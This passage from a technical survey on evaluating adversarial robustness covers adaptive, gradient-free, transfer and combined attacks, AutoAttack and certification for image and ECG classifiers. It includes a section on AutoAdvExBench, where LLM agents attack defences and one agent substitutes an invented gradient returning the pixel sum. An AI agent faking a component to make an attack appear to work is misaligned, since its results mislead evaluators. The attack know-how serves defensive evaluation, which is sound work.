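If no simple substitute exists, the evaluator can train one. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, attacked a detector that scores each patch of an image by its distance to the nearest patch in a stored collection. The nearest patch keeps changing during an attack, so the gradient is too noisy to use. Khan and Krawczyk therefore trained a small network to predict the distance and computed their attack on that network. Unlike BPDA, this attack uses the substitute on both the forward and backward passes. The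 substitute is most accurate near normal patches, where they trained it, so the attack may weaken as the image's patches move away from normal ones.

A trained substitute can also fail outright. In *Keep It Real*, an attack that used one in place of a diffusion model was about as effective as random noise, probably because the substitute could not reproduce how much the model's output varies between runs.

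### Averaging over randomness

If the classifier uses random numbers $r$, the attacker can know how it draws them but not which ones it will draw. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore attacks the average loss, whose gradient is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(f_r(x),y)\big] \approx \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f_{r_j}(x),y).$$

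Each attack step uses $n$ new draws. Suppose the true gradient for one voltage sample is 1, and randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw gives the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging 20 draws raises this to 81%, and averaging 100 raises it to 98%. An evaluator should increase $n$ until robust accuracy stops falling, as they should with the number of steps and restarts.

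Averaging gradients over more random draws does not always produce a working attack. If raising a voltage fools the classifier on half of its random runs and lowering it fools the other half, the two gradients cancel and the average gives the attack no direction, although either change would succeed half the time. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that this kind of averaging makes EOT ineffective against defences that clean images with diffusion models. Their attack concentrates on the random runs that are easiest to fool.

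The evaluator also has to decide what counts as an error when the label can change from run to run. Suppose an altered ECG is misclassified on 30% of runs. If the device takes a majority vote over 50 runs, the attack almost never works. If the device runs the classifier once, the attack works 30% of the time, and an attacker who can submit the same file ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The threat model should state how the device combines its runs and how many submissions the attacker gets.

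### Searching only among inputs that the defence leaves alone

Some defences run a long optimisation loop that replaces each input with a more typical one. The gradient through the loop may vanish or explode. Reparameterisation avoids this by writing the input as $x' = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad\text{for every } z .$$

The defence $g$ doesn't alter these inputs, so the attacker can ignore it and adjust $z$ along $\nabla_z L(f(h(z)),y)$.

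Suppose a pipeline uses such a loop to replace each ECG with the closest trace that contains only frequencies below 40 Hz. Traces built from those frequencies pass through unchanged, so $z$ can list the strength of each frequency, and $h$ adds the corresponding waves together. This trace must still lie within the budget around the original recording. If the original has a lot of noise above 40 Hz, there may be no such trace within the budget, and the evaluator needs another method.

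### Losses that also defeat a detector

A natural way to attack a classifier with a detector is to maximise the cross-entropy loss minus a penalty for detection:

$$L(f(x'),y) - \lambda\max(s(x')-\tau,\,0).$$

This loss can be higher for a failed attack than for a successful one. Suppose there are two classes and $\lambda = 1$. One altered recording has a cross-entropy of 5 but exceeds the detection threshold by 1, so its loss is 4. Another has a cross-entropy of 2, which is enough for a wrong label, and passes the detector, so its loss is 2. Even a perfect optimiser would return the first recording, which the detector flags.

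Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and found inconsistent losses in many of the original evaluations. One loss that avoids the problem above is

$$-\max\big(m(x'),\; c\,(s(x')-\tau)\big),$$

where $m$ is the margin and $c$ is a positive constant that puts the two terms on a similar scale. It is positive only when the label is wrong and the detector score is below the threshold.

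Another approach is to make the altered input look ordinary to the detector. They used it against a defence called The Odds are Odd, which adds random noise to an input and checks how the logits change. The detector computes

$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x) = \big(z_y(x)-z_i(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z_y(x+\delta)-z_i(x+\delta)\big],$$

where $y$ is here the predicted class, $i$ is another class and $\delta$ is the noise. This is how much of the predicted class's lead disappears when noise is added. The detector rejects the input if the loss of lead is too large for any class $i$.

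The invented figures below show why it catches the usual attacks.

| Input | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| PGD example | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Carlini-Wagner example | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |

PGD keeps increasing the loss after it has caused an error, so the network becomes abnormally confident in the wrong class. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error, so a little noise can restore the original label. The developers had also combined PGD with EOT, which keeps the wrong label stable under noise but does not remove the abnormal confidence. They reported that the defence detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon$ = 8/255.

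Tramèr and colleagues picked an unaltered image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to match its logits, by minimising

$$\lVert z(x')-z(x_t)\rVert_2^2 .$$

The altered images always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of them when it used one type of noise and 10% when it used ten types. Applying EOT to the logit-matching loss, so that the match also held under noise, reduced detection to 0%. The detector then rejected a smaller share of altered images than of unaltered ones.

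Expectation over transformation (EOT) had helped the developers little because they applied it to the wrong loss. Logit matching may be less effective on an adversarially trained network, since in earlier work another class's logits were hard to reproduce on such networks.

### Thirteen defences, nearly all already tested adaptively

The share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether these newer defences were robust by attacking thirteen from three leading machine learning conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea. The attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Most were no more robust than a classifier without the defence. The developers acknowledged that the attacks worked in twelve cases and didn't reply in the thirteenth.

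Neither this study nor the 2018 case study gives a failure rate for defences in general. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Breaking the defences required no new techniques.

The table shows how many of the thirteen cases illustrate each of the six themes that they identify.

| Theme | Defences |
|---|---|
| Attack the full defence, or a function close to it | 7 |
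| Find the parts that matter and target them | 6 |
| Change the objective to make the attack simpler | 6 |
| Use a consistent loss | 5 |
| Try different methods of optimising the loss | 5 |
| When adding adversarial training, train on a strong attack | 3 |

The last two themes apply to k-winners-take-all, a defence that deliberately makes gradients useless. In each layer, it keeps the largest outputs, here the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the logits jump. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon$ = 8/255, the developers claimed 13.1% accuracy with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

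Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the margin along a random direction, for changes of up to 0.1% of the pixel range. The margin had flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, so the gradient at any point described only the stretch around that point.

If the slope at one point is useless, the average slope over a wider area may still show which way the loss rises. One adaptive attack estimated this average at each of 100 steps from 20,000 random changes to the image, with a standard deviation equal to the budget. It reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% with ordinary training and to 0.16% with adversarial training.

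The attack needs about two million evaluations per image, far more computation than PGD. The defence had made attacks more computationally demanding but gave little protection against an attacker willing to do the extra computation. It also undermined adversarial training, as thermometer encoding had, because the training attack could not reliably find adversarial examples.

### Cleaning images with diffusion models

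Since 2022, much of the debate has been about purification, in which a generative model cleans the input before classification. DiffPure, the best-known example, adds noise to an image and then removes it in many small steps with a diffusion model. DiffPure's developers reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with estimated gradients, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

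Computing the exact gradient takes too much memory, because the calculations of every cleaning step must be stored, so DiffPure's developers used an approximation, the adjoint method. According to *ADBM* (2024), one later evaluation used a better approximation that still was not the full gradient, and another computed the full gradient but used too few attack steps or random draws. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) combined exact gradients with EOT and found that DiffPure and a similar defence were less robust than their developers had claimed.

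*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) computes exact gradients by saving only the image after each cleaning step. The program then works backwards, recalculating one step at a time, finding its derivative and discarding the other values. This roughly doubles the running time, but memory use no longer grows with the number of steps. Ordinary gradient computation ran out of memory after 150 steps, and one of the defences used 1,500.

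They tested three defences on 510 CIFAR-10 images at $\varepsilon$ = 8/255. Both attacks in the table averaged gradients over 20 random draws. The figures are the percentages of images classified correctly when the classifier's output is averaged over 50 purifications.

| Purification method | No attack | BPDA with EOT | Full gradient with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, continuous diffusion | 93 | 86.08 | 41.76 |
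| Discrete diffusion | 91 | 76.47 | 35.48 |
| Energy-based model | 85 | 49.80 | 6.08 |

The energy-based defence repeatedly makes small changes to the image to increase its likelihood under the defence's model. Its developers had reported 54.90% under BPDA with EOT. Du and colleagues attacked a retrained version with smoother internal functions, so 49.80% is the fairer baseline for comparison with 6.08%. With full gradients, Auto-PGD gave almost the same results as PGD, including 42.75% for DiffPure.

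BPDA does badly against diffusion purifiers because they change even clean images considerably. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that, on clean inputs, blurring and JPEG compression stayed close to the identity function but diffusion models did not. BPDA's approximation therefore suits blurring and JPEG compression better. An ECG evaluator can similarly measure how much the preprocessing changes ordinary recordings.

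### Counting errors when the defence is random

Du and colleagues also re-scored the adversarial examples from DiffAttack, an earlier attack on DiffPure. DiffAttack's developers had reported 46.88% accuracy, but averaging the results for each example over 50 purifications gave 61.57%. They warn that counting an attack as successful the first time a random run of the defense fails can overstate the attack's strength.

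*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) argues that testing only one random purification per image understates the danger, because an attacker can resubmit an image that failed to fool the classifier. It concludes that diffusion-based purification fails once an evaluation allows for resubmission.

These positions apply to different systems. Averaging is right if the deployed classifier averages many purifications, which makes every prediction require more computation. If it purifies once and lets people try again, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one error across the permitted tries.

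DiffBreak also includes an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0%. The attack limits perceived differences between images rather than the ℓ∞ norm, so the result doesn't contradict the 42% above. *TARO* also proposes a new purification defence and reports that it withstands the attack much better, but the only evidence so far comes from the developers' own tests.

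Some new defences still rely on weaker evaluations. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 66.23% across three norms in tests based on BPDA, and *NADD* (2026) uses the adjoint method where it cannot compute full gradients. Testing with BPDA overstated DiffPure's accuracy by 44 points compared with testing with the full gradient, so these figures are hard to interpret until someone repeats the tests with exact gradients. The computation required is a real obstacle. In *Keep It Real*, a successful attack on a weakened defence with only nine diffusion steps took two days on two A100 data-centre processors.

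### What has kept some of its robustness

Adversarial training has held up best, both in the 2018 case study and in later tests with AutoAttack. Diffusion-based purification also seems to have kept part of its claimed robustness. In the tests by Du and colleagues, the two diffusion defences kept 35% to 42% accuracy at the ℓ∞ budget and 68% to 78% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. With 510 images, sampling error alone is about plus or minus four points, and a better attack could lower the figures further. On ImageNet photographs at $\varepsilon$ = 4/255, DiffPure kept 22% accuracy with one classifier and 34% with another, below the claimed 40.93% and 44.39%, but this test used only 100 images.

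Defences that rely mainly on hiding the gradient or recognising the typical traces of known attacks have done much worse. Both k-winners-take-all and The Odds are Odd lost essentially all their claimed protection.

### Can software do this work?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. This is a good argument against relying on a fixed program, but a weaker one against relying on AI agents, which can read a defence's code, write an attack and revise it after seeing the results.

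*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on large language models can break image defences by themselves. The strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of defences written as teaching exercises, but 37% of those in real research code. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% and 13%. Success on exercises is therefore a poor guide to success on real defences, since the two models were nearly equal on the exercises but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences.

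An earlier preprint of the paper (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the test in detail. It uses 51 research implementations of defences and 24 exercises. The agent receives the code, a working version of the classifier, a budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images. To do this, it has to run the defence, make it differentiable, try FGSM and then extend that attack to PGD. The attack succeeds if the classifier's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the clean ones.

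In that version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences running in the required form and made 22 differentiable. FGSM worked on 13 and PGD on 11. In one case, the agent replaced an awkward operation with an invented gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. When obfuscated gradients made PGD fail, the agent never correctly identified a fix. The agents were therefore weakest at forming and testing a hypothesis about why the attack fails, which is what makes an attack adaptive.

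Other failures had more to do with old software. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Each attempt on a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model, so trying several agents is cheap compared with paying an expert.

These scores probably understate what current agents can do, because the benchmark's public log, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In related work, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents discovered state-of-the-art algorithms for attacking language models. That work looks for attacks that carry over between models, so it doesn't show how well agents would break a particular classifier's defence.

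The 2020 claim is too strong as written, since agents have broken many defences without human help. But a defence may survive an agent only because the agent couldn't run the code. An evaluator who uses an agent should check its logs to see how far it got, and should not count a run that never produced a useful gradient as a test.

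## What do gradient-free, transfer and combined attacks add?

Gradient-free attacks search for adversarial examples using only a classifier's scores or labels, and transfer attacks compute them on a different network. Both can find errors that gradient masking hides from an ordinary white-box attack. On most adversarially trained networks they are weaker than a good gradient attack, so evaluators run them alongside it and count an input as robust only if every attack fails on it.

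### Estimating the gradient from scores

A score-based attack sends altered inputs to the classifier and reads the class scores. Each input sent is a query. The simplest way to measure a slope is by finite differences, which means raising and lowering one voltage sample by $h$ and comparing the losses:

$$g_i \approx \frac{L(x+he_i)-L(x-he_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ changes only sample $i$. The full gradient of a 9,000-sample ECG takes 18,000 queries, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), an attack from 2017, keeps the number down by updating a few randomly chosen inputs at a time.

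Two other methods, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) and natural evolution strategies (NES), change all the samples at once. They average over $n$ random patterns $v_j$:

$$\hat g = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{L(x+hv_j)-L(x-hv_j)}{2h}\,v_j .$$

SPSA usually draws each entry of a pattern as +1 or −1, while NES draws each one from a normal distribution. Each pattern takes two queries.

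For the earlier linear ECG classifier, an attacker who knows the harmful direction for every sample can lower the margin by 4.5 with changes of 5 µV. If the attacker gets only a share $s$ of the directions right, the reduction is $4.5(2s-1)$, so $s$ must exceed about 72% to overturn a margin of 2.

| Random patterns | Queries | Directions correct | Reduction in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 54% | 0.4 |
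| 1,000 | 2,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 85% | 3.2 |

The change $h$ need not be tiny. If a pipeline rounds voltages to the nearest 5 µV, a change of 1 µV often reveals no slope, but a change of 5 µV always reveals one. The attack that broke k-winners-take-all likewise used random changes about as large as the budget.

Score-based attacks can still fail if the scores carry too little information. If the classifier whose logits were multiplied by 100 returns only probabilities, small changes to the input leave the output at exactly 1 and 0, so the estimated slope is zero, like the computed one. An evaluator with access to the logits can avoid this by using the margin between them.

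### Random search

Square Attack doesn't estimate slopes at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it for images, where it changes one randomly placed square at a time. For an ECG, a stretch of consecutive samples can take the place of the square:

1. Change every sample by either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, with the same sign over short stretches.
2. Pick a random stretch and set all its changes to $+\varepsilon$ or all to $-\varepsilon$.
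3. Query the classifier. Keep the new version if the margin has fallen, and otherwise go back to the previous one.
4. Repeat with shorter and shorter stretches until the label changes or the queries run out.

Square Attack changes neighbouring values together, which works well against convolutional networks because they detect local patterns. On ImageNet, it needed on average between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier ℓ∞ attack of its kind.

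Andriushchenko and colleagues note that gradient masking doesn't affect Square Attack, because it uses no local gradients. But its random search has weaknesses, especially on randomised classifiers, where a useless change can look helpful by chance. Croce and Hein accepted a change only if it lowered the average margin over 20 runs, and they cut the search to 1,000 steps to save time. On a randomised CIFAR-10 defence, this version reduced accuracy from 82.39% on clean images to 78.61%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, averaging 20 gradients per step, reduced it to 48.81%.

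### Attacks that use only labels

The Boundary Attack can be used when a device returns a diagnosis but no scores. It starts from an input that the classifier labels differently from the original recording, such as a recording of another class. It then moves towards the original in small random steps and keeps only the steps after which the label still differs from the original's.

HopSkipJump replaces most of this random walk with an estimated direction. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, based the estimate on labels collected at the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. The attack works as follows:

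1. Add random noise to the recording until the label changes, or start from a recording of another class.
2. Find the boundary between this version and the original by repeatedly halving the interval in which the label changes. Ten queries locate it to within 0.1% of the starting distance.
3. Add $B$ small random changes $u_b$ to the boundary point. Let $s_b$ be 1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The average $\frac1B\sum_b s_b u_b$ points away from the inputs that the classifier labels correctly.
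4. Take a step in that direction and return to step 2.

If the first round uses 100 random changes and that count grows with the square root of the round number, 50 rounds take about 24,000 queries, plus those for the halving. *Back in Black* (2021) reports that HopSkipJump did better than the Boundary Attack against several defences on handwritten digits with the same number of queries.

Multiplying the logits by 100 has no effect on a label-only attack, because the labels stay the same. Randomness in the classifier does more to disrupt the attack, because the label near the boundary can differ from one run to the next, and a single wrong label sends the rest of the binary search into the wrong interval. Repeating each query and taking the majority label helps, but with 20 repeats the attack needs 20 times as many queries.

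### Transfer attacks

In a transfer attack, the evaluator runs PGD on a substitute network and then gives the altered recordings to the target. The attack never uses the target's gradients, so gradient masking in the target can't make it fail. It often works because networks trained for the same task tend to be vulnerable in similar directions.

The rule for the linear classifier applies here too. If the substitute gives the right direction for 75% of the samples, changes of 5 µV lower the target's margin by 2.25, which is enough to cause an error. At 60%, they lower it by only 0.9. An error is more likely to transfer to the target, despite the differences between the networks, if the attack continues after the substitute makes its first error, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does when $\kappa$ is large.

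The substitute should therefore resemble the target as closely as possible. An evaluator who suspects that one component masks the gradients can retrain the same network without it, keeping the data, the preprocessing and any adversarial training. If the target multiplies its logits by 100, dividing them by 100 gives a perfect substitute. An attacker without the weights can query the target to label recordings, then train a substitute on them, as Biggio and colleagues did with the PDF detector.

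A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, since the substitute may be too different from the target model. For example, the attack that ignored PixelDefend's cleaning step failed completely, although the defence turned out to be weak. The evaluator should at least report how often the attack fools the substitute.

### Modelling an attacker and checking the white-box attack

These attacks have two uses, which need different settings. The first is to simulate an attacker who doesn't have the classifier's weights, so the evaluator limits the attack to what that attacker could do. For example, a fraudster who can submit ten recordings and sees only the diagnosis can't run HopSkipJump on the insurer's system, but can prepare a transfer attack offline and submit the ten most promising results.

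The second use of gradient-free attacks is to check a white-box attack such as PGD. For this check, the evaluator has no reason to limit the number of queries or withhold the logits. If a gradient-free attack succeeds on a recording where PGD failed, PGD missed an adversarial example.

This check has to compare results recording by recording, because totals don't show which recordings each attack succeeded on. PGD might fool the classifier on 40 of 100 recordings and Square Attack on 30. If 10 of those 30 are among the 60 on which PGD failed, then PGD missed adversarial examples for at least a sixth of those 60.

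### Combining attacks input by input

Suppose a classifier labels all of 100 unaltered recordings correctly, and two attacks with the same budget each fool it on 40 of them. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%. If both attacks succeed on the same 10 recordings, together they fool the classifier on 40 + 40 − 10 = 70, and robust accuracy is at most 30%. The overlap can't be calculated from the separate totals, so the evaluator has to save each attack's result for every recording.

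For attacks that look for the smallest harmful change, the equivalent is to keep the smallest change any of them found for each recording.

To save time, an evaluator can run the fastest attack first and each later attack only on the inputs that withstood the earlier ones. The combined result is the same, but without each attack's results on the whole set, the evaluator can't compare the attacks for signs of gradient masking.

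A randomised classifier makes some errors by chance, so the evaluator should choose the best attack for each recording and then test its result on fresh random draws.

### AutoAttack's four components

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is a fixed combination of four attacks that counts results in this way:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy takes 100 steps towards any wrong label.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the difference of logits ratio (DLR) takes 100 steps towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels.
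- The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest harmful change, with 100 steps for each of the same nine labels. It treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current point and moves to it while staying close to the original. On the linear ECG classifier the boundary really is flat, so the first jump should find the smallest ℓ∞ change, about 2.2 µV.
- Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries.

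The targeted DLR for a wrong label $t$ is

$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\left(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\right)},$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$th highest logit. It needs at least four classes, one more than the untargeted DLR. The PhysioNet classifier has exactly four, so an evaluator can use this loss but has to reduce the number of targets from nine to three.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic networks. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. For the remaining network, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy 0.03 percentage points higher than the developers' figure, which came from a form of PGD with 180 restarts.

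The table shows why the combination contains four attacks. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly. Defences A, B and C are other published CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | No attack | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Developers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
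| Mądry and colleagues, digits | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Defence A | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Defence B | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Defence C | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |

The cross-entropy attack barely works on Defence A, and FAB finds no adversarial examples on k-winners-take-all, where Square Attack is by far the strongest. The targeted DLR attack is the most reliable, never more than 12 points behind the best single attack on any of the 49 networks. On Defence C, combining the attacks lowers accuracy 2.2 points more than the best single attack does.

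On ordinary adversarially trained networks, the extra attacks change little. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for each attack on a leading CIFAR-10 network. Targeted DLR alone reduced accuracy to 67.78%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 67.73%. Square Attack alone reduced it only to 74.05% and used about six times as many forward passes as targeted DLR. For such a network, Square Attack is mainly a check for gradient masking.

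### RobustBench

*RobustBench* ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It is still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes AutoAttack as its standard tool.

Among the RobustBench networks that Pan and colleagues (2025) tested, the highest accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71% on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 and 59.64% on ImageNet at 4/255. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 CIFAR-10 network has 44.04%. The RobustBench leaderboard also lists each network's best-known accuracy, which is the lowest that any attack has reached (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022).

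The benchmark excludes defences whose gradients are generally zero, randomised networks, and networks that run an optimisation loop to classify an input. A fixed attack is least reliable against these defences. The benchmark also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack's own checks suggest that its estimate of robust accuracy is too high.

### Where AutoAttack falls short

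Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the k-winners-take-all defence to 18.50%, while an adaptive attack reduced the accuracy of a version of the same defence to almost zero.

For randomised defences, Croce and Hein used a modified AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 runs. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can restore the correct label. In all nine cases, this version reduced accuracy to 6 to 38 points below what the defence's developers had reported. Running the standard version on a randomised ECG classifier would be a weaker test.

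If a defence has a step without useful gradients, three of AutoAttack's four components may fail, leaving only 5,000 random queries. AutoAttack also has no term for a detector. Either case calls for an adaptive attack.

Some papers shorten AutoAttack to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, takes 40 steps instead of 100 and tests a quarter of the images. It reports accuracies about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's. That error is small for a single network but could change the order of closely ranked ones.

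### Stronger or cheaper combinations

Pan and colleagues report that evaluating the two top-ranked CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack took about 115 and 177 hours on one V100 processor. Their alternative, the Constraint Relaxation (CR) Attack, lets the perturbation slightly exceed the budget during part of the search, but counts a success only if the altered image still fools the network after projection back into the budget. It reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 RobustBench networks, with about 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes.

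CR Attack lowers accuracy only slightly more than AutoAttack does. On the top CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 73.59% under CR Attack and 73.71% under AutoAttack. Without the relaxed budget, CR Attack also gave 73.71%, so most of its computational saving probably comes from other choices, such as omitting Square Attack. That omission makes it a poor replacement for AutoAttack when an evaluator suspects gradient masking. The *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) uses CR Attack as a supplement and keeps AutoAttack as the standard.

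Pan and colleagues also compared the two attacks image by image. On one network, CR Attack fooled every image that AutoAttack fooled, plus 18 more. When they repeated AutoAttack on those 18 images with 100 different random seeds, it never succeeded on 10 of them. On a second network, CR Attack fooled 15 images that AutoAttack missed, and AutoAttack fooled 5 that CR Attack missed. That network's accuracy was 67.21% under CR Attack, 67.31% under AutoAttack, and 67.16% when only images that withstood both attacks were counted as correct.

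In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined attacks that look for the smallest harmful change. They ran a procedure on 17 networks to choose how many forward and backward passes to give each attack, up to a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 per image. They then compared the combinations with AutoAttack on 13 other networks, at the usual budgets.

| Norm | Networks on which 12,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack | Average difference in robust accuracy |
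|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack is therefore still slightly stronger for the norm that most papers use. It also needed less computation here, at most about 7,000 passes per image, although it measures accuracy at only one perturbation budget. The largest gap was on an ImageNet network under an ℓ2 budget of 3, where AutoAttack left 20.3% accuracy and the new combination left 15.5%. The new combinations contain only white-box gradient attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that they don't faithfully evaluate defences with masked gradients or non-differentiable parts.

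They suggest stopping early when a new defence's curve after 4,000 passes lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, since more passes can only lower the new defence's curve. This shows which defence does better under their attacks, but not which is more robust, because a different attack might still break the established one.

### How code and compute change an attack's apparent strength

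Two implementations of the same attack can give very different results. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and the benchmark kept the best adversarial example found, even if it wasn't the last.

They scored each attack by its optimality, which compares its curve of accuracy against budget with the curve from all the attacks combined image by image. If $A$ is the area under the attack's curve, $A^*$ the area under the combined curve, $\rho$ the clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which the combined curve reaches zero, then

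$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

Suppose clean accuracy is 90% and the combined curve reaches zero at 20 µV, so $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ is 18. If the areas under the curves are 9 for the attack and 6 for the combination, the attack's optimality is (18 − 9)/(18 − 6), or 75%. No attack reached 100% on average, so even the best one missed some smaller changes that other attacks found.

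For ℓ1 budgets on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the number of random starts, one in the original and five in ART. The extra starts used up the allowed passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. The ART version might do much better with a higher limit on passes, so its score reflects the limit as well as the code.

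An attack's original code is not always its strongest implementation. On ImageNet, the original code scored 36.2% for ℓ2 and 39.1% for ℓ∞, while the AdvLib version scored 95.9% and 97%. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. An evaluator who kept the original code's default loss would have greatly overestimated these networks' robustness.

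The limit also affects comparisons between attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack normally takes many thousands of steps. Cinà and colleagues had to shorten it to fit within 2,000 passes, so their scores for it don't describe the full attack. A paper can also make its new attack look better than it is by giving it more passes than the older ones.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 summary of this work, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues advise practitioners to check an attack's code before relying on it. One way is to run the attack on a RobustBench network and compare the result with the published figure. This tests the code on images, so an ECG evaluator also needs to check the version adapted to ECGs, for example by planting a known adversarial example. The evaluation report should give the library and its version, the loss, the numbers of steps and restarts, and the total passes per recording.

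## When can robustness be proved instead of tested?

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a given input alters the classifier's label. For small and medium-sized networks, evaluators can often compute certificates by analysing the network's arithmetic, especially if the developers trained the network to make this easier. For larger networks, they can certify a modified classifier that labels many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label. Both approaches work best when the permitted changes are small.

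### A lower bound to set beside the upper bound

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that also have a certificate. Some inputs without one may still be robust, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give figures for six image networks trained to be easy to certify. A program called α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. In the last column below, every timeout counts as possibly robust. All figures are percentages. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 categories.

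| Data, ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 66.04–72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 60.28–74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 35.49–36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 34.60–35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 27.81–30.17 |
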